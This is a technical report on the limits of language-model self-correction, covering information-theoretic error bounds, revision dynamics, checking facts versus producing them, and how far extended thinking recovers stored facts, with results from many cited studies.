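If the weights hold no information about a birthday, this gives 1 − 1/8.51, or about 0.88. If they hold 3 bits, it gives 1 − 4/8.51, or about 0.53.

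A pure guess at a birthday is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the lower bound of 0.88 is loose. The proof allows one bit, the maximum, for uncertainty about whether the final answer is right. When a model is almost certainly wrong, that uncertainty is only about 0.03 bits. Using this value, and counting only the 364 other dates as possible truths when a guess is wrong, raises the bound to exactly 99.7%.

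The simpler bound is even weaker when there are few candidates. With four options it gives a minimum error of 50%, although random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, and with two options it gives a minimum of zero. The bound is therefore of little use for multiple-choice tests, though the theorem behind it still holds.

With 3 bits, however, 0.53 is close to the best any model could do. Most models with 3 bits would do worse, because the error also depends on which 3 bits they have. The table below, which is not from Zhao and colleagues, applies the definition of mutual information to three imaginary models.

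| What the weights hold | Error rate |
|---|---|
| A date for everyone, right 47% of the time, with nothing to mark the right ones | 53% |
| The exact date for 35% of people, and nothing about the rest | 65% |
| A period of about 46 days for everyone | 98% |

The model with exact dates for 35% of people has a higher error rate but might be the most useful, because it could decline to answer about everyone else. The model with a date for everyone cannot distinguish its false dates from its true ones.

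These are averages over many people, so a model with no information about one person could still guess the right date by luck. There is also no practical way to measure how many bits a real model's weights hold about a given birthday, which makes the bound more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

Fano's bound counts abstention as an error. Zhao and colleagues also derive a version for false answers alone:

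share of questions answered falsely ≥ share attempted − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

A model that has no birthdays stored and names a date every time must be wrong on at least 88% of birthdays. If it attempts only half of them, the theorem's minimum falls to 38%. The true error rates are just under 100% and 50%. The theorem does not determine how often a model attempts an answer. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the argument to working out a pupil's misconception from a wrong answer in algebra. If two misconceptions would produce the same answer, more reasoning by a fixed model cannot tell them apart without a new response from the pupil. The paper similarly cautions that whether the extra reasoning also makes the model overconfident is a separate, empirical question.

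### Relaxing the premises

Few facts are as arbitrary as birthdays. If nine in ten authors on a list write in English, a model that knows nothing about one of them will be right 90% of the time by answering "English". For uneven candidates like these, Zhao and colleagues replace log₂ m in the top of the fraction with the actual uncertainty:

error rate ≥ (H(A) − I − 1)/log₂ m.

When one candidate is very likely, H(A) is small and the bound permits high accuracy even with no stored information. A revision could then raise the score by replacing an unusual guess with a common one.

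Many questions also combine stored facts with reasoning. To answer a physics problem, a model may have to recall a law and then apply it. Zhao and colleagues write the answer to such a question as a function of the prompt and some background knowledge. More computation can improve the reasoning and help the model retrieve knowledge that its weights contain, but it can't supply a law that is missing from the weights.

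Feedback from outside the model provides a second source of information about the true answer. The limit is then the combined information in the weights and the outside source, which may be much more than the weights hold alone. Zhao and colleagues found that extra computation did raise accuracy when one of their models could search for documents.

An oracle label on a randomly guessed birthday provides about 0.03 bits of information on average, out of the 8.5 needed to identify the date. On a question with two equally likely answers, such as the *Reflexion* one about the two musicians, the label provides one bit, which is enough to determine the answer.

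Changing the weights between attempts would not necessarily remove the limit, even though the model would no longer be fixed. If a model trained on its own revised answers, its new weights would depend on the true answer only through the old ones. To gain information about a birthday, it would have to train on text that contained that information.

### Information-limited and compute-limited cases

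The theorem compares the final answer with the weights, not with the first answer. Revision can therefore improve on a first answer that failed to use information the model had.

Zhao and colleagues call a case compute-limited when the model has enough information about the answer but fails to extract or use it, so more computation may help. For example, the model may have stored a birthday but not recalled it, or recalled it and then made a mistake in calculating from it. They call a case information-limited when the available information is weak, as when the model never stored the birthday.

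Logic puzzles are the extreme case of problems limited by compute. The conditions in a SAT problem determine which solutions are valid, so the prompt leaves no uncertainty in the information-theoretic sense. Because information theory doesn't account for how hard it is to work out what the data imply, it sets no limit on the gains that Stav and colleagues found on these problems.

The term "compute-limited" may make some cases sound easier than they are. The weights could hold a fact in a form that no reasonable prompt retrieves. The information would then count toward I(A; weights) but never reach the transcript, however long the model continued. For example, a model might be able to produce Lincoln's birthplace only by completing one memorised sentence, and the procedure might never begin that sentence.

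*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two cases in small reasoning models. When a model was stuck because it lacked knowledge, the experimenters inserted either a prompt to reflect, such as "Wait, let me double-check", or relevant information written by the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro that did not include the answer. The information improved the models' chances of success substantially more than the prompts did, and larger models benefited more from it. Notes from a stronger model may also contain useful reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole difference to facts.

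Information can also be lost between the transcript and the final answer. After a revision, the transcript still contains the first answer, so it holds at least as much information as before. Accuracy may still fall if the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as GPT-3.5 did with Terry's yogurt bill.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) explains how even a fairly reliable review can lower accuracy. A review matters only when it disagrees with the first answer, and in those cases it may be less reliable than the first answer. Suppose a model's first answers to yes-or-no questions are right 90% of the time and its review independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time. The two disagree on 26% of all questions, with the first answer right on 18% of all questions and the review right on 8%. Letting the review overrule the first answer therefore lowers accuracy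 from 90% to 80%.

A better rule for choosing between the answers might avoid this loss. Zhang reports that always revising lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 80.8% to 72.3% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. When a separate classifier used features of the first answer to decide whether to revise, accuracy was 86.0%. The classifier had been trained on labelled examples, which provided outside information about when the model tends to be wrong. Zhang treats the result as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the test was fully independent of the choice of classifier.

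### Repeating the revision

The accuracy formula from the beginning of this report can be applied again and again. If the keep rate k and the fix rate r are the same in every round, accuracy approaches the limit

L = r/(1 − k + r).

This is also the break-even point calculated earlier. A model that starts below L improves with each round, and one that starts above it gets worse. The distance to L shrinks by a factor of k − r each time, so if A is the first accuracy, then

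accuracy after t rounds = L + (k − r)ᵗ · (A − L).

Suppose that a model keeps 90% of its right answers and fixes 5% of its wrong ones. The limit is 0.05/0.15, or 33.3%.

| Rounds of revision | Starting from 60% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| 10 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| 20 | 34.4% | 32.4% |

Even if a model keeps 90% of its correct answers in each round of review, the losses accumulate. With birthdays, where a random replacement for a wrong answer is right one time in 364, repeated review would eventually bring accuracy down to 2.7%.

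*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang et al., EMNLP, November 2025) derives this limit and compares it with experiments. In each of five rounds, the researchers gave the model the question and its latest answer, then measured accuracy. They tested eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. The measured accuracy curves were close to those the formula predicted from a single round.

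In another test, Llama-3-8B started with answers the researchers had chosen, with anywhere from 0% to 100% of them correct. Its accuracy always moved toward the same value. When all the starting answers were correct, the model abandoned some of them, although it had no indication that they were wrong.

If an oracle label protects every right answer, k is 1 and the limit is 100%, even for facts the model lacks, because repeated guessing will eventually produce every correct date. At a fix rate of 1/364, however, correcting half of the wrong birthdays would take about 252 rounds.

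*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) concludes from the same mathematical model that a language model will eventually give more right answers than wrong ones if it fixes wrong answers at even a slightly higher rate than it spoils right ones and continues for long enough. This is because the limit is above 50% whenever r is greater than 1 − k. But for unknown birthdays, the fix rate is so low that few language models could meet this condition.

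### Are the rates constant?

The formula treats all wrong answers alike. *MarkovScale* (2026) defends this as a deliberate simplification that predicts accuracy well enough in practice. The simplification is a poor one when only some errors come from missing facts.

For example, a model might have stored the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and at first get 40 of those right and none of the others. In each round it keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 80% of its errors on the stored facts, but none of its errors on the missing ones. After one round, 46 answers are right. The measured keep rate is 95% and the measured fix rate is 8/60, or 13.3%, so the formula predicts that accuracy will rise to 73%. Accuracy actually levels off at about 47%, because nearly all the errors left after the first round are on missing facts, and the fix rate falls to 5.9% in the second.

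Yang and colleagues start with separate rates for each question, which would allow for this difference, but then assume that the averages over a whole dataset stay constant. They checked this assumption directly on Llama-3-8B, whose rates hardly changed from round to round. The other curves fit well, which suggests that drift was small on those benchmarks over five rounds. They did not sort the questions in any test by whether the model had stored the answer.

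*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) tested what happens when the mixture of questions changes. In the main experiment, one model solved arithmetic problems of five complexity levels after reading another model's worked solutions. This was not intrinsic self-correction, but the same calculation applies. With Llama 3.2 supplying solutions to Mistral, average rates predicted the new accuracy to within 0.8 points when the mixture stayed the same. When the test contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

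Reitich found similar errors when he chained two steps, the second being a review by a third model. Predictions of final accuracy from a single set of rates were off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

His analysis also shows that we can learn little about the rates from accuracy alone. In Huang and colleagues' test on GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183. It could have fixed none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

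Both rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell toward a lower limit. Zhang tested five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the most neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers caused more new losses than new repairs.

The limit L applies to one model, one prompt and one set of questions, and it can be close to 100%. At DeepSeek V3.1's keep and fix rates on the SAT problems, for example, it is about 99%. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because the limits they measured were not very high, but that claim is too strong.

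### People and models revising under the same conditions

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared model revision with human revision. Five models and groups of 10 to 15 crowdworkers answered the same questions, then received an earlier answer with its explanation and decided whether to change it. They worked on three tasks:

- Estimating from each of 908 film reviews the rating, from 1 to 10, that the reviewer had given.
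- Choosing which of four lines of reasoning would lead to a given answer, right or wrong, for 709 mathematics questions from a collection called MalAlgoQA.
- Answering 250 questions about the order of events in a passage, from a collection called TISER.

The score for film ratings is the average squared error, so lower is better. The others are accuracies.

| | Film ratings | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
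| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, while the models got worse at film ratings and changed little on the other two. Two newer models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively, on MalAlgoQA.

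To test whether the models were using their first answers at all, Tao and colleagues ran each task ten more times in two ways, with the model either revising its first answer or answering afresh without seeing it. On MalAlgoQA, revising and answering afresh gave statistically indistinguishable results for four of the models, and revising was worse for Claude. On film ratings, revising was worse for all five. Tao and colleagues conclude that revision is better understood as re-generation, in which the model produces another answer influenced by the first, than as correcting errors.

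Claude's result on TISER is an exception. Its accuracy was 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with a fresh answer, and this difference (p = 0.002) remains significant after correcting for all 15 comparisons. The paper's text nonetheless states that no model gained significantly.

Other results also suggest that revision is more than just another attempt. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. They were much worse at finding the right replacement. When Tao and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, Mistral and Llama each fixed 17% of them, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have fixed 33%. Much of the benefit of this feedback came from right answers, which the models almost always kept once told they were right.

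The prompt probably caused part of the damage. It introduced the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. A more neutral prompt for film ratings led to far fewer changes and reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

Tao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to a lack of external information. They say a model that can draw only on its own earlier answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right one. The "information gain" they report is, as they acknowledge, a rescaling of accuracy or squared error. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative.

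This explanation does not account for why people improved when they revised their own answers without external information, or why other models made large gains on SAT problems without outside help. A lack of new information rules out improvement only if the first answer already made full use of the information available.

The crowdworkers' first answers probably did not use all the information available to them. Their first film ratings were less accurate than any model's, and someone who has skimmed a review or misread a question can gain a lot by reading it again. Some may also have seen new information before their second attempt. Tao and colleagues' figures for agreement among people on the second attempt combine those who revised their own answers with those who revised someone else's. If the scores in the table also combine these groups, part of the human gain comes from reading another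 person's answer and reasons.

In all three tasks, the prompt contained the material needed to answer (the review, the lines of reasoning or the passage), so the comparison has little bearing on questions that require a fact the respondent doesn't know. If the crowdworkers had been asked for the birthday of someone they had never heard of, a second attempt would have helped them no more than it helps a model.

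## Whether a model can check a fact it cannot produce

People often recognise a name they could not recall. If language models can do something similar with facts, checking an answer might help even when the model cannot produce the right one on demand. It could reject a wrong date, guess again and recognise the right one when it came up. Intrinsic self-correction depends on this kind of ability. If a model's judgments of its answers are unrelated to whether they are right, revision will discard right answers as readily as wrong ones.

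It isn't obvious that a model could check a fact it cannot produce. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model normally gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. If checking relied on the same probabilities, it would always favor the first answer. Checking can help only if it uses the weights differently from answering. The theorem about information in the weights allows this, since a first answer may leave some of that information unused.

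### Facts, puzzles and matters of taste

The generation-verification gap takes different forms in different tasks. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three:

- A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in sudoku.
- An aesthetic gap exists when a model can tell good writing from bad but cannot write as well itself. Self-Refine's large gains in conversation probably belong here.
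- A factual gap exists when a model does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?"

A finished sudoku grid, like the logical formulas discussed earlier, contains everything needed to check it, whereas a birthday does not.

Checking a fact may still be somewhat easier than producing it. A model that checks an answer only has to choose between "yes" and "no", while a model that produces one has to find the right sequence of words from its whole vocabulary. Seeing the proposed answer may also help the model recall the fact. For example, models can sometimes pick out a fact from multiple-choice options when they cannot produce it because the question reverses the order in which they learned it.

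### Almost no gap on trivia questions

Two papers reported discouraging results. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a first answer. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between checking answers and producing them separately for trivia, mathematics and sudoku.

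Song and colleagues had a model answer each question 128 times and then rate every answer. They discarded the answers with low ratings and calculated

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

A gap of zero means the ratings did not help find the right answers. To get a rating, the researchers showed the model a question and an answer, then compared the probability that its next word would be "Correct" with the probability that it would be "Incorrect". They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, because that training can itself include self-improvement.

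Song and colleagues took 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, and compared two ways of choosing which answers to keep. The last column of the table gives the gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the same kind of rating.

| Model | Accuracy on trivia | Gap, keeping the best-rated fifth | Gap, keeping ratings of at least 0.8 | Gap on mathematics, best-rated fifth |
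|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 points | −0.05 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points | 5.3 points |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 points | −0.05 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 points | −0.05 points | 2.4 points |

On trivia, none of the gaps reached one point. Two older families, Qwen-1.5 and Llama-2, had gaps between −2.3 and 0.8 points. Song and colleagues suggest that whether a model can answer a trivia question depends only on whether it trained on the relevant fact, and that checking therefore adds little.

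The sudoku results show that an easy check is not enough either. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, 8.8% of the 72B model's attempts were correct, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, presumably because they could not reason well enough to apply the rules, even though the prompt explained how to check a grid.

One weakness of the trivia test is that it relied on one-word ratings. On mathematics, these ratings lowered Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy by 5.6 points, while ratings given after written reasoning raised it. However, one-word ratings worked for all four Qwen-2 models on mathematics, so the rating method alone is unlikely to explain why these models gained nothing on trivia.

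Newer models show a similar division between tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped more on logic puzzles, sudoku and mathematics than on exam questions requiring specialist or general knowledge.

### Training models on invented facts

Researchers cannot easily find out how often a real trivia fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They created 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, which made 1,500 training sentences.

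The researchers trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), a smaller one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one with 11 to 14 billion. They trained the models only on the statements. To test production, they asked questions such as "What cures Blue Striped Axzazari?" To test checking, they proposed an answer and asked both whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect, which offsets any general tendency to say yes.

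The experiment had three phases.

As the eight models learned the facts, all of them got better at checking answers before they got better at producing them. At some points in training, a model judged proposed answers well above chance but produced almost none of the right ones. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never fully closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

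The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and those that had trained longer on the invented facts retained more of the ability to check them.

Finally, the researchers returned to models that had learned the original facts and trained them on sentences with new answers. The models then produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones too, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences marked the old answer as wrong, and real news often doesn't either. If a model in this state gave an outdated answer, that answer would probably pass the model's own check.

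The wrong answers in this experiment were fairly easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers proposed Hoibalbali as a cure for a real disease, such as malaria. A model can reject that using information it learned about malaria. It could therefore pass the test by recognizing "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" as a familiar pair, even if it couldn't tell Hoibalbali from another invented drug for the same disease. Models also accepted both old and new answers, which suggests that some of this checking relied more on familiarity than on knowledge of which answer was right.

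### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues infer that a model needs less exposure to a fact in training to check it than to produce it. If so, a model with very little exposure can do neither, one with somewhat more can check the fact but not produce it, and one with enough can do both.

They looked for the same regimes in commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them:

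- For closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which get the most coverage, the wrong candidates were within 2% of the true price.
- For the scores of NBA basketball games, they changed the final score by one to ten points.
- For winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which attract little lasting attention, they changed two of the five main numbers.

The models passed through the regimes in the expected order. They were generally better on recent events than on old ones. They reached the regime with both abilities earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

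Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle regime for GPT 5.4. It produced the right score for 50% of them, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4's judgements of the two scores are independent, it will accept only the right one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in about 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

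The paper's average gaps make the middle regime look wider than it is. GPT 5.4 scored 73% on checking and 45% on production, an apparent gap of 28 points. But a model that knew nothing would score 50% on checking by guessing and close to zero on production. Davidson and colleagues define a correction for guessing but do not apply it to these averages.

A rough correction, not from the paper, is to subtract the share of wrong candidates a model accepts from the share of right candidates it accepts. If the model accepts both at the same rate whenever it doesn't recognise the fact, the difference is the share of facts it recognises.

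| Model | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Estimated share recognised | Share produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% | 36% | 46% | 45% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 71% | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 17% | 65% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 25% | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% | 44% | 34% | 36% |

The average gap disappears on this estimate. (The table leaves out GPT 5.4 nano, which produced almost no right answers and accepted more wrong candidates than right ones.) The estimate may be too low, because a model that knows roughly where the share index closed could accept a price 1% away. The averages also combine all three regimes. For the 2013 basketball games, the same calculation suggests that the models recognise 68% of the answers and produce 50%, so a gap remains. The middle regime probably exists in these models, but it covers a limited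 range of facts.

More reasoning did not close the apparent gap. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still produced the right answer 45% of the time. It accepted more of the right candidate answers, but also slightly more of the wrong ones.

A test on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, found traces of the multi-verse state. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

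The models never declined to judge a candidate answer, but several sometimes declined to produce one. A model may therefore answer "I don't know" when asked for a lottery result but still label a user's proposed result correct or incorrect.

### Why the two studies disagree

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song found this result because the facts in Natural Questions are so well covered that the models could both produce and check them, which closed the gap. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly, and the smallest answered 6.5%.

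A better explanation is that the two studies gave the models different answers to check. Davidson and colleagues proposed the right answer themselves, as a user might, while Song and colleagues used only answers that the model had produced. If none of the model's 128 attempts at a question was right, there was no right answer to keep, and the gap was zero even if the model would have recognised the right answer. The gap was also zero if all 128 were right, so Song's method could detect recognition only for questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts but not others.

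The results are therefore compatible, because a model may recognise some facts when a person suggests them, yet gain almost nothing from sorting through its own answers. Song's result is more relevant to intrinsic self-correction, where no one suggests the right answer.

### The model's own wrong answers

Intrinsic correction of facts can help only when a model can check a fact it cannot produce. If the model can do neither, its judgment of its own guess is also a guess. If it can do both, its first answer is usually right already, and revision is more likely to make it worse than to improve it.

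Even in the middle regime, the model has to reject its wrong answer, come up with the right one and then prefer it. Davidson and colleagues define a separate measure for a model that judges its own answers, but did not test whether models can improve by choosing among several of their answers. The wrong candidates in their tests were mostly random alterations of the truth. A model's own wrong answer is a harder case because the model found it most plausible.

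Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 closed-book general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and then judge its answers. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It accepted only about 31% of plausible wrong answers that it had not given. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of authorship, because a model's own errors fall on questions it finds hard, while the other wrong answers may have been to questions it could answer easily.

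*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates some of these causes. Six models judged answers to questions about medical images, and the analysis accounted for differences in how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing its errors are. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced that answer itself. This could be because models are biased toward their own answers or because a model that makes a mistake usually lacks the knowledge to see it, and either would make self-correction harder.

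Lu and colleagues found that models accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more alike. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checks by a model from a different family. Self-checks may help less partly because some newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models.

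Gemma nonetheless improved on TriviaQA, from 75.5% to 79.2%, with no outside help. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it judged to be wrong and 27% of those it had accepted. Between 28% and 40% of its changes led to a right answer, whether or not it had detected an error. Its stated confidence in its first answer helped predict whether it would detect an error, but not whether it could correct one. The improvement is good evidence that reviewing an answer can recover some facts, although Kumaran and colleagues did not compare it with the result of a vote among several first answers.

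### When the right answer never comes up

A model can't choose the right answer unless it produces that answer at some point. To measure how often this prevents a correction, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong.

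Gekhman and colleagues ranked the answers with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. On average, the models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and the top-ranked answers 23.7%. The latter figure rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to every list that lacked it. For about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once.

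One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually generated BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. It sometimes generated "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. The classifier still ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

These figures are probably better than a model could achieve by reviewing its own answers, because the classifier was trained on outside information, namely labelled answers to other questions. Asking the models directly whether an answer was true gave a less accurate ranking in every test.

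*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that many factual errors begin with the first token of the answer. Supplying the correct first token and letting the model continue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers, depending on the model. Some of this gain comes from the hint itself, since a model that knows only that the answer is a city beginning with "P" may guess Paris.

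To separate recognition from guessing, one experiment compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some ability to recognise the beginning of an answer they would not have produced.

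Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question starting from each of 36 possible first characters, then choose the answer it was most confident in. The right answer was among the candidates for two thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in the wrong answer it had started on its own. They conclude that choosing between such candidates will require evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

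## Whether longer thinking recovers a fact

Some stored facts never come up in a model's ordinary attempts to answer, and thinking gives the model another way to reach them. Two groups of researchers got results that seem to disagree about whether this works, mostly because they measured different things. The first compared no thinking with some, and found that thinking recovered about half of the stored facts that models otherwise failed to recall. The second compared some thinking with more, and found that the extra thinking hardly raised accuracy and often led to more wrong answers.

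### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to measure how many facts a model has encoded and how many of those it can recall. They sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. A language model picked out facts that were hard to guess, had a single answer and would not change over time, then wrote questions about them. An automated check used web search to discard any fact whose questions had several possible answers. After some manual checks, 2,150 facts remained.

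One of the tested facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. In the encoding tests, the model received the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. In the knowledge tests, it had to name the bassist without the passage, and to name the band given the bassist. The researchers turned thinking off during the encoding tests because a model that thinks might work out or guess a fact it has not stored.

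The combined results put each fact into one of five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the fact is encoded, and the model knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the fact is encoded, but the model knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the fact is encoded, but the model does not know it even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails the encoding tests but knows the fact with thinking. It may have worked the fact out or guessed it, or the tests may have missed that it was stored.

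Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models, including these six.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
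| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. The larger Gemma 3 models had encoded far more facts than the smaller ones, but many of the additional facts were hard to recall.

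The standard for knowing a fact is much stricter than the standard for encoding it. A model that always names a band's bassist correctly but can't name the band from the bassist does not count as knowing the fact. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. Asking only direct questions would reveal about half as many recall failures as the headline figure suggests.

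Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. Reverse questions were generally harder than direct ones, but this difference mostly disappeared when the models could choose from four options.

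### How much thinking recovers

For GPT-5, facts that were encoded but not directly recalled made up 33.7% of the benchmark. Thinking recovered 64% of them (21.5 of the 33.7 points). Across the seven models trained to think before answering, this share ranged from 42% to 64%, which the paper rounds to 40–65%.

Thinking recovered a much smaller proportion of the facts that the models had not encoded. The paper reports this as 5–20% in its results section, 5–15% in a figure caption, and less than 20% in an appendix. The profile shares support the wider range, from about 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19% for GPT-5 mini. Some of these values are based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro recovered about six of only about 40 non-encoded facts, while GPT-5 mini recovered nearly 70 of about 360. If the encoding tests missed some stored facts, the rate for facts that were truly absent would be even lower.

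Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least visited pages and 11.3 points for the most visited. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made six of the seven models trained to think consistently right on more questions, as well as right at least once on more questions. The gain in consistency suggests better recall. If thinking only made a model's answers more varied, one of them would be more likely to be right by luck, but the model would not be consistently right on more questions.

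The Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step. With this prompt, the three larger models answered more questions correctly at least once but were less consistent. Gemma 3 27B recovered only 21% of the encoded facts it had failed to recall directly. Telling a model to think may therefore help less than training it to, although the model families also differ in other ways.

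### Facts that are not on Wikipedia

Models were likely to have stored the benchmark's facts. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers tend to favour it as training text, and they excluded facts that change over time. They acknowledge that the results may not hold for other sources.

The 95–98% encoding rate doesn't cover recent, private or specialist facts, and it can't be assumed for them. A recent event may have happened after a model's training text was collected. Private facts, such as a relative's birthday or the price a company pays its supplier, may never have been in that text. Specialist facts may appear only in a manual or a single journal article.

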